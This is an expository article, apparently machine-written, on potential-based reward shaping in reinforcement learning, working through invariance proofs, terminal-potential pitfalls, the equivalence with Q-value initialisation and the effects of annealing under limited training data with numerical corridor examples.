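# Potential-based reward shaping with limited training data, and what annealing the shaping weight restores

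## Rewards, shaping and the question at issue

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total of numerical reward. Reward shaping gives the agent extra reward during training, usually for signs of progress, so that it learns faster. In potential-based reward shaping, a restricted form dating from 1999, the designer assigns a number to every state of the task, and the extra reward for a move depends only on the numbers of the states before and after it. This shaping cannot change which behaviour is best for the task. However, an agent with little training data may still learn the wrong behaviour, so many practitioners reduce the extra reward as training goes on.

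### A corridor with one reward

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward.

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of four states, A, B, C and G. It starts at A and can step left or right, but a step left from A hits the wall and leaves it at A. Reaching G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Every other move gives a reward of 0. Together, these rewards are the task reward, which defines the true objective.

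A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It gives each state either one fixed action or a probability for each action. The discounted return is the sum of the rewards that follow, where each reward is multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step it is delayed. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight from A to G earns a return of 0.81, because the single reward comes on the third move and is multiplied by 0.9 twice.

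The state value V(s) is the expected return from s under a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards. For the policy "always right", the state values are 0.81 at A, 0.9 at B and 1 at C. Stepping left at C and then walking right again gives a return of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is 0.19 less than stepping right at C.

The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average action in the same state. For an agent that chooses left or right by coin toss at every step, the value of state C is about 0.74. Stepping right from C is worth 1, so its advantage is about 0.26, and the advantage of stepping left is about −0.26.

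### Two ways of learning

Q-learning keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action. After each move it forms a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received and the maximum runs over the actions available in the new state. It then moves Q(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards that target. Using the learner's own estimate in the target is called bootstrapping, and it lets an error at one state spread to the values of its neighbours. Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) use Sarsa for their experiments in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. If every estimate in the corridor starts at zero and α = 0.5, the first walk from A to G changes only Q(C, right), which rises to 0.5. The second walk raises Q(B, right) to 0.225. The third is the first to change an estimate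 at the start, raising Q(A, right) to about 0.10.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy's parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, determine the probability π(a | s) of each action. The learner runs the policy, estimates the advantage of each action it took, and changes θ by α × (estimated advantage) × ∇ log π(a | s). Actions that did better than average become more probable and the others less so. The advantage estimate normally depends on a critic, which is a learned estimate of future reward, like the table of Q values in Q-learning. The learner can wait for the episode to end and subtract the critic's V(s) from the return that followed, or it can bootstrap after a single step and use r + γV(s′) − V(s). Shaping rewards affect these two estimates differently.

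### Why a single reward makes learning slow

Neither method has anything to learn from until the agent receives its first reward. In the corridor, an agent that chooses each move by coin toss needs 12 moves on average to get from A to G, though the shortest route takes three. In a corridor 100 moves long, the average is 10,100. If a wrong step sends the agent back to the start instead of back one place, a corridor of only 20 moves takes about two million moves on average.

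Riding a bicycle is closer to that last case. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) described an agent on a simulated bicycle whose only feedback was a punishment when it fell over. The agent received the bicycle's lean, the first and second derivatives of the lean, and the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars. At each time step it chose a torque for the handlebars and could also shift its weight. By the time the bicycle falls, the agent has steered a little in both directions, and the punishment doesn't show which of those movements caused the fall. In one training run, none of the first 151 attempts got further than 7 metres. On average the agents fell about 500 times before they could keep their balance.

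Randløv blamed the slow learning partly on sparse feedback. She also considered sparse feedback a great practical strength, because the designer only has to mark which states are good and which to avoid, and doesn't need to know the right action. Shaping gives up some of this strength, because the designer must also supply an opinion about how to reach the goal, and that opinion can be wrong.

### The cyclist who rode in circles

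Balancing was the easier half of the project. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, also wanted the agent to ride to a particular place, and for this they borrowed from behavioural psychology the idea of rewarding partial progress. Their own account of what happened first appears in the lecture slides of Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They paid the agent for driving towards the goal and charged it nothing for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. (Some retellings, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) among them, have it circling the goal.)

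The modified reward function rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal and didn't penalise it for heading away, so each circle increased its total reward. The learning worked properly, since circling was a good solution to the problem that the modified reward defined.

Klassen gives a simplified version of the case. Each move has a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal, so a move forward now gives 2 while a move back still gives -1. Going forward and back therefore gains 1 each time, and an agent that repeats this for long enough collects more reward than the goal gives.

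The fix is to subtract as much reward for a move back as the designer adds for a move forward. In the toy example, the successive states can be numbered 0, 3, 6 and 9, with each move's bonus equal to the new state's number minus the old one's. A move forward still gives a net reward of 2, but a move back now gives −4, so the round trip gives −2, as it did without a bonus.

### The shaped reward, worked through

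The number attached to a state is its potential, Φ(s), and it is meant to express how promising the state is. With discounting, the shaping term for a move from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). A shaping weight β sets its size relative to the task reward R, so that the agent trains on

R + β[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)].

Suppose the designer of the corridor task guesses Φ(A) = 0.2, Φ(B) = 0.5 and Φ(C) = 0.8. The episode ends at G, so the potential of G is the terminal potential, which is usually set to zero. With γ = 0.9, the calculation for the direct walk from A to G is as follows.

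| Move | Task reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward, β = 1 | Shaped reward, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| C to G | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Discounted return from A | 0.81 | −0.2 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The agent now gets feedback on its first move, which is the reason to use shaping. On the last move, however, the shaping term subtracts 0.8 from the reward for arriving. Over the whole walk the shaping terms sum to −0.2, which is −Φ(A) and is fixed before the agent acts.

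Shaping again subtracts 0.2 when the agent takes a wasteful route. If the agent goes from A to B, back to A, and then on to G, its task return is 0.656 and its shaped return at β = 1 is 0.456, so the direct walk keeps its lead of 0.154. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping of this form leaves the optimal policies unchanged, a property known as policy invariance.

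### Can harmless shaping mislead?

The cancellation in the corridor holds for complete returns, but a learner midway through training has seen only some moves, and its value estimates still contain error. In practice, training normally uses a limited number of interactions, which is called finite-sample training. This limit is pressing when the task reward comes from a slow simulator, as it can when the task is to lay out components on a chip.

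Suppose the corridor also has a side room D, whose only door leads to B, and the designer wrongly gives D a potential of 0.9. With β still at 1, the mistake is harmless once learning is complete. From B, entering D is then worth 0.229 in shaped reward and stepping to C is worth 0.4, and the gap of 0.171 is the same as in the unshaped task. But if a Q-learner tries each move once while its estimates are all still zero, its target is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31 for entering D and 0.22 for stepping to C, so D looks better. The shaping reward that corrects this, −0.45, comes when the agent leaves D, and the learner has not yet experienced it.

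In an overrated room one step deep, the correction comes on the next move, and the learner soon recovers. Where the overrated region is large, the correction may come late or in small amounts, and a learner with limited data could use up much of that data there. How often this happens, and how much harm it does, depends on the learning rule, the initial estimates and how the agent explores. The theorem concerns the optimal policies of the shaped problem and does not involve any of these three factors. The first half of the question is therefore whether shaping that leaves the optimal policies unchanged can still mislead a learner with limited data, and if so, how.

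The other half concerns the common remedy, annealing, which reduces β during training by a preset schedule, such as a straight line or half a cosine wave, usually down to zero. The rationale is that guidance helps most at the start, when the learner has nothing else to go on, and that by the end the agent should be training on the task reward alone. But annealing also changes the reward while the agent is learning from it. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods that revise the shaping signal during training, Bahrpeyma (2026) notes that the classical guarantee applies to a fixed potential. He found limited theoretical guidance on how a changing signal interacts with bootstrapping, and he lists the relation between the speed of change and the learner's stability as unresolved.

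### What "restored" can mean

People who anneal β often describe the result as a return to the true task. This claim may be about the objective, the learner's value estimates or its final policy, and evidence for one version may not support the others.

The objective is the simplest thing annealing could restore. When β reaches zero, the agent trains only on the task reward. This would correct the problem with the cyclist's progress bonus, which had made riding in circles the better policy. With a potential-based term there is much less to correct, because the optimal policies are the same as for the task reward alone at every value of β.

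The correct values, however, do depend on β. Under the policy "always right" in the original corridor, the shaped values at β = 1 are 0.61 at A, 0.4 at B and 0.2 at C. At β = 0 they are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the order of the states is reversed. If a critic has learned the shaped values perfectly and β then drops to zero in one step, its estimate for C is immediately too low by 0.8, and only further experience can correct it. A gradual schedule splits the same total change into small steps, and whether the critic keeps up depends on how fast β falls and how much data it receives in the meantime.

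The final policy is how the agent acts when training stops, and most users care about its score on the task reward. This policy can be correct even when the learned values are wrong. If a Q-learner's estimates for both actions at C are too low by the same 0.8, stepping right still has the higher estimate. The policy can also stay wrong long after β reaches zero. An agent that learned early to turn into the side room, and has since almost stopped exploring, rarely steps from B to C, so it gets little of the experience it needs to learn that the turn is a mistake.

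## What the invariance proof guarantees and what it assumes

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a policy is optimal for the task reward exactly when it is optimal for the shaped reward. Porteus published a similar result in 1975 under the name "transformation method" (course notes, *Reward Shaping*, 2025). The proof takes a few lines of algebra, but it relies on conditions that an ordinary implementation can easily break.

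### The shaping terms cancel along a trajectory

Take an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Leaving β aside for the moment, the discounted shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The agent collects γΦ(s₁) when it arrives at s₁ and pays back the same amount when it leaves. It does the same at s₂ with γ²Φ(s₂). All that remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For an episode of T moves, the remainder is

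γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

whatever route the agent took in between. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this with a conservative force such as gravity, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on its two ends.

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because it doesn't choose where it starts. The other term, γ^T Φ(s_T), must also be out of its control. In an episode that never ends, this term shrinks to zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In an episode that ends, setting the terminal potential to zero removes it. Shaping then subtracts exactly βΦ(s₀) from the return of every complete trajectory from s₀. This is true of each run, even in a random environment, so the cancellation doesn't depend on averaging over runs.

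### Every action value shifts by the same amount

The usual proof uses action values, and Klassen sets it out for β = 1. Any other weight only replaces Φ with βΦ, which is itself a potential. The starting point is the Bellman equation, which defines the optimal value of an action as the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)].

Here E is the average over possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Now subtract βΦ(s) from both sides. Inside the average, add γβΦ(s′) and subtract it again. The added copy joins the reward. The subtracted copy can move inside the maximum, because it is the same for every a′. The result is

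Q*(s, a) − βΦ(s) = E[R + β(γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − βΦ(s′))].

The reward on the right is now the shaped reward, and Q* − βΦ appears on both sides in the place where Q* stood before. So Q* − βΦ solves the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, that equation has only one solution, and therefore

Q*_β(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − βΦ(s).

Shaping shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. At state C of the corridor, the task values are 1 for stepping right and 0.81 for stepping left. They become 0.2 and 0.01 at β = 1, and −7 and −7.19 at β = 10, so stepping right stays ahead by 0.19.

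In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model's progress scores as the potential. They checked the invariance result by listing every deterministic policy of a three-state task. Moving forward twice earns a reward of 1 on the second move, while staying put gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to the start. With γ = 0.9, the best return without shaping is 0.9. They tried four potentials, including an adversarial one with values 10 to 20 times the task reward. The adversarial potential lowered the best return to −5.05, but moving forward twice remained the best policy under all four.

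### More than the optimum survives

The algebra also works for a policy that is not optimal. When the maximum is replaced with the average over the policy's own actions, that policy's state values and action values still shift by −βΦ(s). *Reward Shaping* proves this by backward induction from the last step of an episode, where the shift follows directly.

Shaping shifts a state's value and its action values by the same amount, so every advantage stays the same. For the agent that chooses by coin toss, shaping at β = 1 lowers the value of state C from about 0.74 to about −0.06 and the value of stepping right from 1 to 0.2, so the advantage of stepping right is still about 0.26.

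Shaping also preserves the ranking of policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives this from the fact that shaping changes every policy's value by the same amount. From state A, "always right" earns 0.81 on the task reward and the coin-tosser about 0.43. At β = 1 they earn 0.61 and 0.23. If the starting state is random, every policy loses β times the average starting potential, so the order is still the same.

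The difference in return between the two policies is also still 0.38. This makes the theorem useful for imperfect policies, and training rarely produces a perfect one. A policy within 0.05 of the best shaped return is also within 0.05 of the best task return. Percentages of the best return can change, however. The coin-tosser earns 53% of the best task return but only 38% of the best shaped return, so a training curve that plots shaped return as a share of the maximum can make a policy look better or worse than it is.

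*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) treats two rewards as interchangeable whenever they differ only by potential shaping, then searches among such versions for one that people can read more easily.

### Why other added rewards lack the guarantee

Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that the potential-based form is necessary. Any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process). According to Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), every added reward that is not potential-based changes the optimal policy in some decision process.

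As a rough explanation, suppose an added reward totals 5 along one route from a state and 3 along another. We can then construct a task in which the agent chooses freely between the two routes and the task reward is 1 higher on the second. With the added reward, the first route becomes better by 1, so the best choice changes. To prevent this in every such task, an added reward must have the same total along every endless route from a given state. Jenner and colleagues proved that any reward with this property is the shaping term of some bounded potential.

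They also showed that partial knowledge of the environment often doesn't make any other form safe. A designer may know, for instance, that an agent on a grid can never move diagonally. The potential-based form is still the only safe one if the agent might be able to choose between any two possible successors of a state.

A designer who knows the exact transition probabilities has other options. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes one called S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for individual outcomes but keeps the expected reward of each action. If an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, the designer can add 1 for reaching X and subtract 1 for reaching Y without changing the average. But if X actually comes up 60% of the time, the action's average reward rises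 by 0.2, which may be enough to make it score higher than a better action.

The necessity clause therefore means only that other forms of shaping lack a guarantee that covers all possible dynamics, and Bahrpeyma warns against reading it as a ban on them. Designers often use reinforcement learning because they can't write down the transition probabilities, and without those they usually can't check whether another form is safe.

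### An exact theorem and an inexact learner

The values in the proof of policy invariance are properties of the problem, determined by the rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor before any agent starts to learn. The proof contains no estimates, so the theorem holds regardless of how much the agent has trained. People sometimes say that invariance "holds only in the limit of exact value estimates", but this wrongly attributes the approximation in the agent's learning to the theorem.

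A learner needs accurate value estimates to benefit from the theorem. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value will choose the best action only if its estimates rank the actions correctly, and the theorem puts no limit on how long that takes. The agent could also choose wrongly without shaping, but the potential changes which mistakes it is likely to make early on. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some learning rules, the potential acts just like a set of starting values.

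Hounwanou and colleagues separate the policy that training should settle on from the speed of learning, and conclude that a poor potential "can only slow learning". Parr similarly warns that a terrible potential can slow convergence and waste exploration, but considers the damage limited because the optimal policy is unchanged. Both are right about the final policy if training runs to completion. With a fixed budget, "only" understates the risk, because training may stop before the agent has recovered.

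### The discount factor and the size of the potential

For the terms to cancel, the γ in the shaping term must equal the agent's discount factor. Parr notes that people sometimes leave the discount out and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If the agent still discounts future rewards, each move then adds an extra reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′), so the agent earns a little more for every step it spends in states with high potential.

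In the corridor with γ = 0.9, this leftover reward can make it better never to finish. Suppose that β = 2 and the agent is at C. Entering G gives 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. Stepping back to B gives −0.6 and returning to C gives 0.6, so repeating this forever gives a discounted return of about −0.32, which is better than finishing. Never finishing becomes the better choice once β exceeds about 1.56. With the correct discount in the shaping term, shuttling forever returns −1.6 at β = 2, and finishing is better by the full task reward of 1. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, concludes more generally that the undiscounted difference is not safe in a discounted problem unless the designer fits it to the particular transition probabilities.

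The proof also needs the potential to be bounded when episodes can go on forever. A finite set of states guarantees this, because one of them must have the largest potential, but an infinite set doesn't. For example, suppose the states form an endless line numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with γ = 0.9 and a potential that starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 10/9 from each state to the next. For an agent that starts at 0 and always moves right, the growth of the potential exactly offsets the discount, so γ^T Φ(s_T) = 1 for every T and the shaping terms are all zero. An agent that stays at 0 receives −0.1 on every step, which adds up to −1 after discounting. At β = 1, shaping therefore makes the return for moving right higher by 1 relative to staying at 0, although the task itself may give both the same return.

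If γ = 1, later terms are not discounted, and a bounded potential is not enough. Klassen also requires every policy to eventually reach an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave and where it receives no further reward. The potential of that state must be zero for the values to shift by exactly −Φ(s).

### The potential at the end of an episode

Most practical training uses episodes that end, so the final term γ^T Φ(s_T) deserves the most care. Grześ showed how this term can reverse an agent's choice between two terminal states, g₁ and g₂. Entering g₁ gives no reward and entering g₂ gives a reward of 100, but the designer has assigned g₁ a potential of 1,000 and g₂ a potential of 10. Leaving out the departure term, which both choices share, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for entering g₁ and 100 + 10γ for entering g₂. The agent therefore prefers g₁ whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1,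 and nearly all practical discount factors are far above that.

The original paper excluded shaping rewards for actions taken in goal states, but agents don't act there. Grześ observed that the problem arises one move earlier, when the agent enters the goal state and the shaping term includes that state's potential.

He had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward to zero on the last move. This fails too, because the sum then stops one step sooner and leaves γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1)) − Φ(s₀). Differences in potential between the possible second-to-last states can then mislead the agent just as differences between final states can. Keeping the last shaping term but setting the final state's potential to zero within it does work, because the last term then cancels any gain or loss in potential accumulated along the way.

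Grześ requires the last state of a trajectory to have zero potential, even when the trajectory ends only because the program cuts off each episode after a fixed number of steps. Any state can be the last one under such a cutoff, and the same state can keep its normal potential in trajectories that pass through it.

A stopped episode needs this special treatment because stopping cuts off a correction. Jenner and colleagues note that a terminal state can always be modelled as a state that loops back to itself forever. If shaping continued inside the loop, each step would give the agent a reward of (γ − 1) times the terminal potential. With γ below 1, the discounted sum of these rewards would be minus the terminal potential, which would cancel what the agent received on arrival. If the program stops at the first arrival, the agent never receives these rewards.

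The leftover term appears in the check by Hounwanou and colleagues, where one of the potentials was 1 in every state. A shift of −Φ(s₀) alone would have lowered the best return from 0.9 to −0.1, but they report 0.71. The difference, 0.81, is the terminal potential of 1 discounted over two moves. They say this term vanishes, which is true for an endless trajectory but not for a two-move episode. It did no harm here because the task has only one ending, and a positive potential there increases the return for reaching it.

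A negative potential at the only terminal state can make the agent avoid it. If G in the corridor has a potential of −2, then at γ = 0.9 and β = 1, stepping from C into G gives 1 − 1.8 − 0.8 = −1.6. Wandering forever without reaching G is worth −0.8, so the agent does better by staying away. Without discounting, equal terminal potentials are harmless whatever their value, because each episode ends exactly once and the same constant is added to every return. Grześ confirmed this by writing the task as a linear program. Setting all terminal potentials to zero is simpler and works with or without discounting.

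### Two endings

An undiscounted task with two endings shows what a wrong terminal potential does as β changes. Ending A has a task return of 1.0 and a potential of 0. Ending B has a task return of 0.8 and a potential of 0.5. If the start state has a potential of 0 and the program keeps the terminal potentials, the shaped return is 1.0 for A and 0.8 + 0.5β for B.

| β | A, potentials kept | B, potentials kept | A, set to zero | B, set to zero |
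|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

If the terminal potentials are kept, B becomes the better ending under the reward the agent receives once β exceeds 0.4. No amount of data helps, because even an agent with perfect estimates would choose B. If the terminal potentials are set to zero, A is better by 0.2 at every β.

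Annealing can repair the faulty version because A becomes the better ending again when β drops below 0.4. A linear schedule from 1 to 0 reaches that point after 60% of the training run, and until then it trains the agent towards the wrong ending. Setting the terminal potentials to zero corrects the objective from the start of training, so annealing is not needed to correct it.

An agent may still choose B in the corrected version because it has not yet experienced the correction, which is also why the side room looked attractive in the corridor. Suppose β = 1 and each ending lies two moves from the start. The state just before B has a potential of 0.5, the state just before A has a potential of 0, and the task reward comes on the last move. After trying only the first move in each direction, a Q-learner whose estimates began at zero has a target of 0.5 for heading towards B and 0 for heading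 towards A. The last move into B pays 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the last move into A pays 1.0. Once the learner has experienced both and passed the results back to the start, B is worth 0.8 and A is worth 1.0. Here more data does fix the mistake, provided that the agent keeps trying both directions for long enough.

A developer can tell the two faults apart without training an agent. The developer runs one complete episode to each ending from the same start state, computes the shaped return and the task return of each episode with the agent's own discount factor, and subtracts the task return from the shaped return. If the shaping is correct, the difference is −βΦ(s₀) for both endings. In the faulty version at β = 1, it is 0 for A and 0.5 for B.

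## Calculations for Q-learning: the potential as a starting guess

Wiewiora proved in 2003 that a tabular Q-learner with potential-based shaping makes exactly the same updates as an unshaped one that starts from different estimates. The potential works as a first guess at the value of each state. If the guess is wrong, the agent needs data to correct it, and the shaping weight β determines how large the error is at the start.

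### Two learners that make the same updates

Two Q-learners experience the same sequence of moves and use the same step size α. The shaped learner trains on R + β[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] and starts with every estimate at zero. The plain learner trains on the task reward R alone, but starts with Q(s, a) = βΦ(s) for every action in state s. By the theorem, each entry Q(s, a) in the plain learner's table always equals the shaped learner's entry plus βΦ(s).

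This is true at the start by construction. Suppose it is still true just before a move from s to s′ with task reward r, and write Q for the shaped learner's table. The plain learner's error, which is its target minus its current estimate, is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + βΦ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + βΦ(s)].

As in the invariance proof, the potential of s′ can move outside the maximum. The expression becomes

r + β[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

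which is the shaped learner's error. Both learners therefore change their estimates by the same amount, and the difference between the tables stays at βΦ(s) after this move and every later one.

Take the corridor with side room D as an example, with γ = 0.9, β = 1 and α = 0.5. When the agent first steps from B into D, the shaped learner's target is 0.31, so its estimate rises from 0 to 0.155. The plain learner's target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so its estimate rises from Φ(B) = 0.5 to 0.655. When the agent leaves D, the shaped estimate for leaving falls from 0 to about −0.155 and the plain estimate falls from 0.9 to about 0.745. The plain estimates still exceed the shaped ones by 0.5 at B and 0.9 at D.

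The plain learner's table also makes it easier to see why D looked attractive. D is worth 0.81 and C is worth 1, but the table starts D at 0.9 and C at 0.8. Most of the mistake comes from the guess for C, which is 0.2 too low, while the guess for D is only 0.09 too high.

Q-learning fixes the value of a terminal state at zero and never updates it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) derives from this that the terminal potential must be zero. A terminal potential of 0.5, as in the faulty version of the task with two endings, corresponds to a starting guess that the learner can never revise.

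### Conditions for the equivalence

The two learners keep experiencing the same moves only if they also choose actions in the same way. Wiewiora showed that they do whenever the choice depends only on the differences between action values in a state. Greedy, ε-greedy and softmax selection all meet this condition. Greedy selection takes the action with the highest estimate, ε-greedy does the same but picks a random action with a small probability ε, and softmax makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its value.

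A rule that made the probabilities proportional to the values themselves would break the equivalence. At C in the corridor, an agent using this rule would step right 55% of the time with the task values of 1 and 0.81, but 95% of the time with the shaped values of 0.2 and 0.01.

The potential and its weight must also stay fixed, because no single set of starting values can reproduce the effect of a β that changes during training. The proof covers tabular learning. It extends to Sarsa and related methods that learn from differences between successive estimates, but Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it holds for arbitrary learning rules or neural networks.

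This result is easy to overstate, even when the Q-values are stored in a table. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) concludes in an appendix that shaping leaves learning efficiency unchanged. This is true if the unshaped learner's values start at the potential, but not in the usual comparison, where they start at zero and the learner has no guidance before its first reward. The same appendix cites a more useful finding by Dann and colleagues (2022) that under ε-greedy exploration, what matters is how optimistic the starting values are compared with the potential.

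### A large weight is a large initial error

If the shaped learner's estimates start at zero, the plain learner's initial error for an action is βΦ(s) − Q*(s, a), where Q* is the action's optimal value. The same potential can therefore give an accurate starting guess at one weight and be far off at another. If Φ(C) is 1, the true value of C in the corridor, the starting guess is correct at β = 1. At β = 10 the guess is 10, and the agent must learn to lower it to 1.

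The amount of data this takes depends on the step size α. Each visit keeps a fraction 1 − α of the old estimate, so after n visits the weight on the starting guess is the product of these n fractions.

Suppose an agent goes to one of two states, x or y, in each episode, and one more move then ends the episode. There is no discounting, and the terminal potential is zero. State x is worth 1.0, and the agent's estimate of it is already correct. State y is worth 0.2, but its estimate starts at βΦ(y) = 10. The agent goes to the state with the higher estimate. In the shaped version of the task, with a potential of zero at the start state, the agent receives 10 on entering y and 0.2 − 10 = −9.8 on leaving it.

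With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate for y after n visits is 0.2 + 9.8 × 0.9ⁿ. It is 1.07 after 23 visits and 0.98 after 24, so the agent needs 24 visits before it prefers x. If β is ten times larger, the estimate starts at 100 and the agent needs 46 visits, which is only 22 more because each visit removes a tenth of the remaining error.

Now let the step size on the nth visit be 1/(n + 1). The estimate is then the average of the starting guess and the n returns seen so far, (10 + 0.2n)/(n + 1), and y falls below x after 12 visits. With a starting guess of 100, it takes 124 visits. The number of visits needed grows almost in proportion to β.

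These counts assume that the agent looks up the value of y directly. A Q-learner normally also keeps a separate estimate for the move into y, and updates it towards an estimate for y that is still wrong. If both start at 10 and the step size is 0.1, the move into y stays overrated for 40 visits instead of 24. In a longer chain of overrated states, the correction has to pass through more estimates.

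### Underrated states get less data

The opposite error takes longer to correct. Suppose the agent values y correctly at 0.2, but its estimate for x starts at −10. With a step size of 0.1, raising that estimate above 0.2 takes 25 visits to x, about the same as before. But the agent now prefers y and visits x only when it explores. With ε = 0.1 and two options, it visits x in 5% of episodes, so 25 visits take about 500 episodes.

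| Starting error | Visits needed, step size 0.1 | Episodes | Visits needed, step size 1/(n + 1) | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y starts at 10 | 24 | about 25 | 12 | about 13 |
| y starts at 100 | 46 | about 48 | 124 | about 131 |
| x starts at −10 | 25 | about 500 | 13 | about 260 |
| x starts at −100 | 46 | about 920 | 126 | about 2,520 |

An agent that overrates a state visits it and corrects the estimate, but an agent that underrates a state avoids it and so collects little of the data that would change the estimate. Each episode spent at y loses 0.8 in task reward. The total loss before the agent changes its preference is about 19 with the overrated start at 10 and about 380 with the underrated start at −10. If training stops after 200 episodes, the agent with the underrated start has visited x only about 10 times, its estimate for x is still about −2.8, and the final policy goes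 to y.

The agent may never recover if it doesn't explore. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, give an example with one state and two actions, which have rewards of 0.1 and 1. Both estimates start at zero, which is too low. The estimate for whichever action the agent tries first rises above zero, and a greedy agent then repeats that action forever. The first choice is random, so the agent has an even chance of settling on the action with the reward of 0.1.

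This can happen even when the potential ranks the states perfectly. In the original corridor, let the potential be minus the number of moves left, which gives −3 at A, −2 at B and −1 at C. If the agent's first action at A is to step left into the wall, it stays at A, and the shaping term is 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3. The estimate for stepping left rises above zero while the estimate for stepping right is still zero, so a greedy agent goes on bumping into the wall. The plain learner's table explains why. Both actions at A start at −3, far below their true values, so almost any experience looks like an improvement. (Adding a constant to every non-terminal potential changes these starting values, and so it also changes early learning.)

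Wiewiora gave a similar warning, based on earlier work on goal-reaching tasks. If the starting values are below the optimal ones, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, whereas it grows only polynomially with optimistic starting values in a deterministic environment. Lim and DeJong compared starting values for ε-greedy learners with ε = 0.1 and a constant step size of 0.05, and also found that optimistic values can speed up learning exponentially.

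In *Convergence of Optimistic and Incremental Q-Learning*, Even-Dar and Mansour proved that a greedy learner that never explores at random reaches a near-optimal policy with high probability if its starting values are large enough. Their method sets every starting value to the highest possible return divided by the weight that the starting value will still have after T visits. An action's estimated value then stays at or above the highest possible return until the agent has tried the action T times. With a step size of 1/(n + 1) and T = 50, the starting value would be 51 times the highest possible return.

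However, the guarantee applies to long training runs. If a potential overrates 1,000 states as badly as y, and each needs its own 24 visits, the agent needs 24,000 visits to correct them. Overrating is the easier error to recover from, but an agent limited to 10,000 visits would still run out of data.

### How quickly the starting error fades

Tabular Q-learning converges to the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes meet two conditions. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the learner can overcome a starting error of any size, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that random variation in the rewards averages out. A step size of 1/(n + 1) meets both conditions. A constant step size of 0.1 fails the second, so the estimates never fully settle when rewards are random.

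These conditions don't determine how quickly the starting error fades. In the example with x and y, the return from y was known exactly at the end of each episode. Bootstrapping can make the error fade much more slowly, because the target contains part of the same error. In the extreme case, a state leads only back to itself and gives no reward, so its true value is 0. If its estimate starts at 10 and γ = 0.9, the target is 0.9 times the current estimate, and a step size of 0.1 removes only 1% of the error per visit. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 230 visits, compared with 22 if the target were exact. A closed-off region of overestimated states behaves in much the same way, since each state's target comes from another overestimated state.

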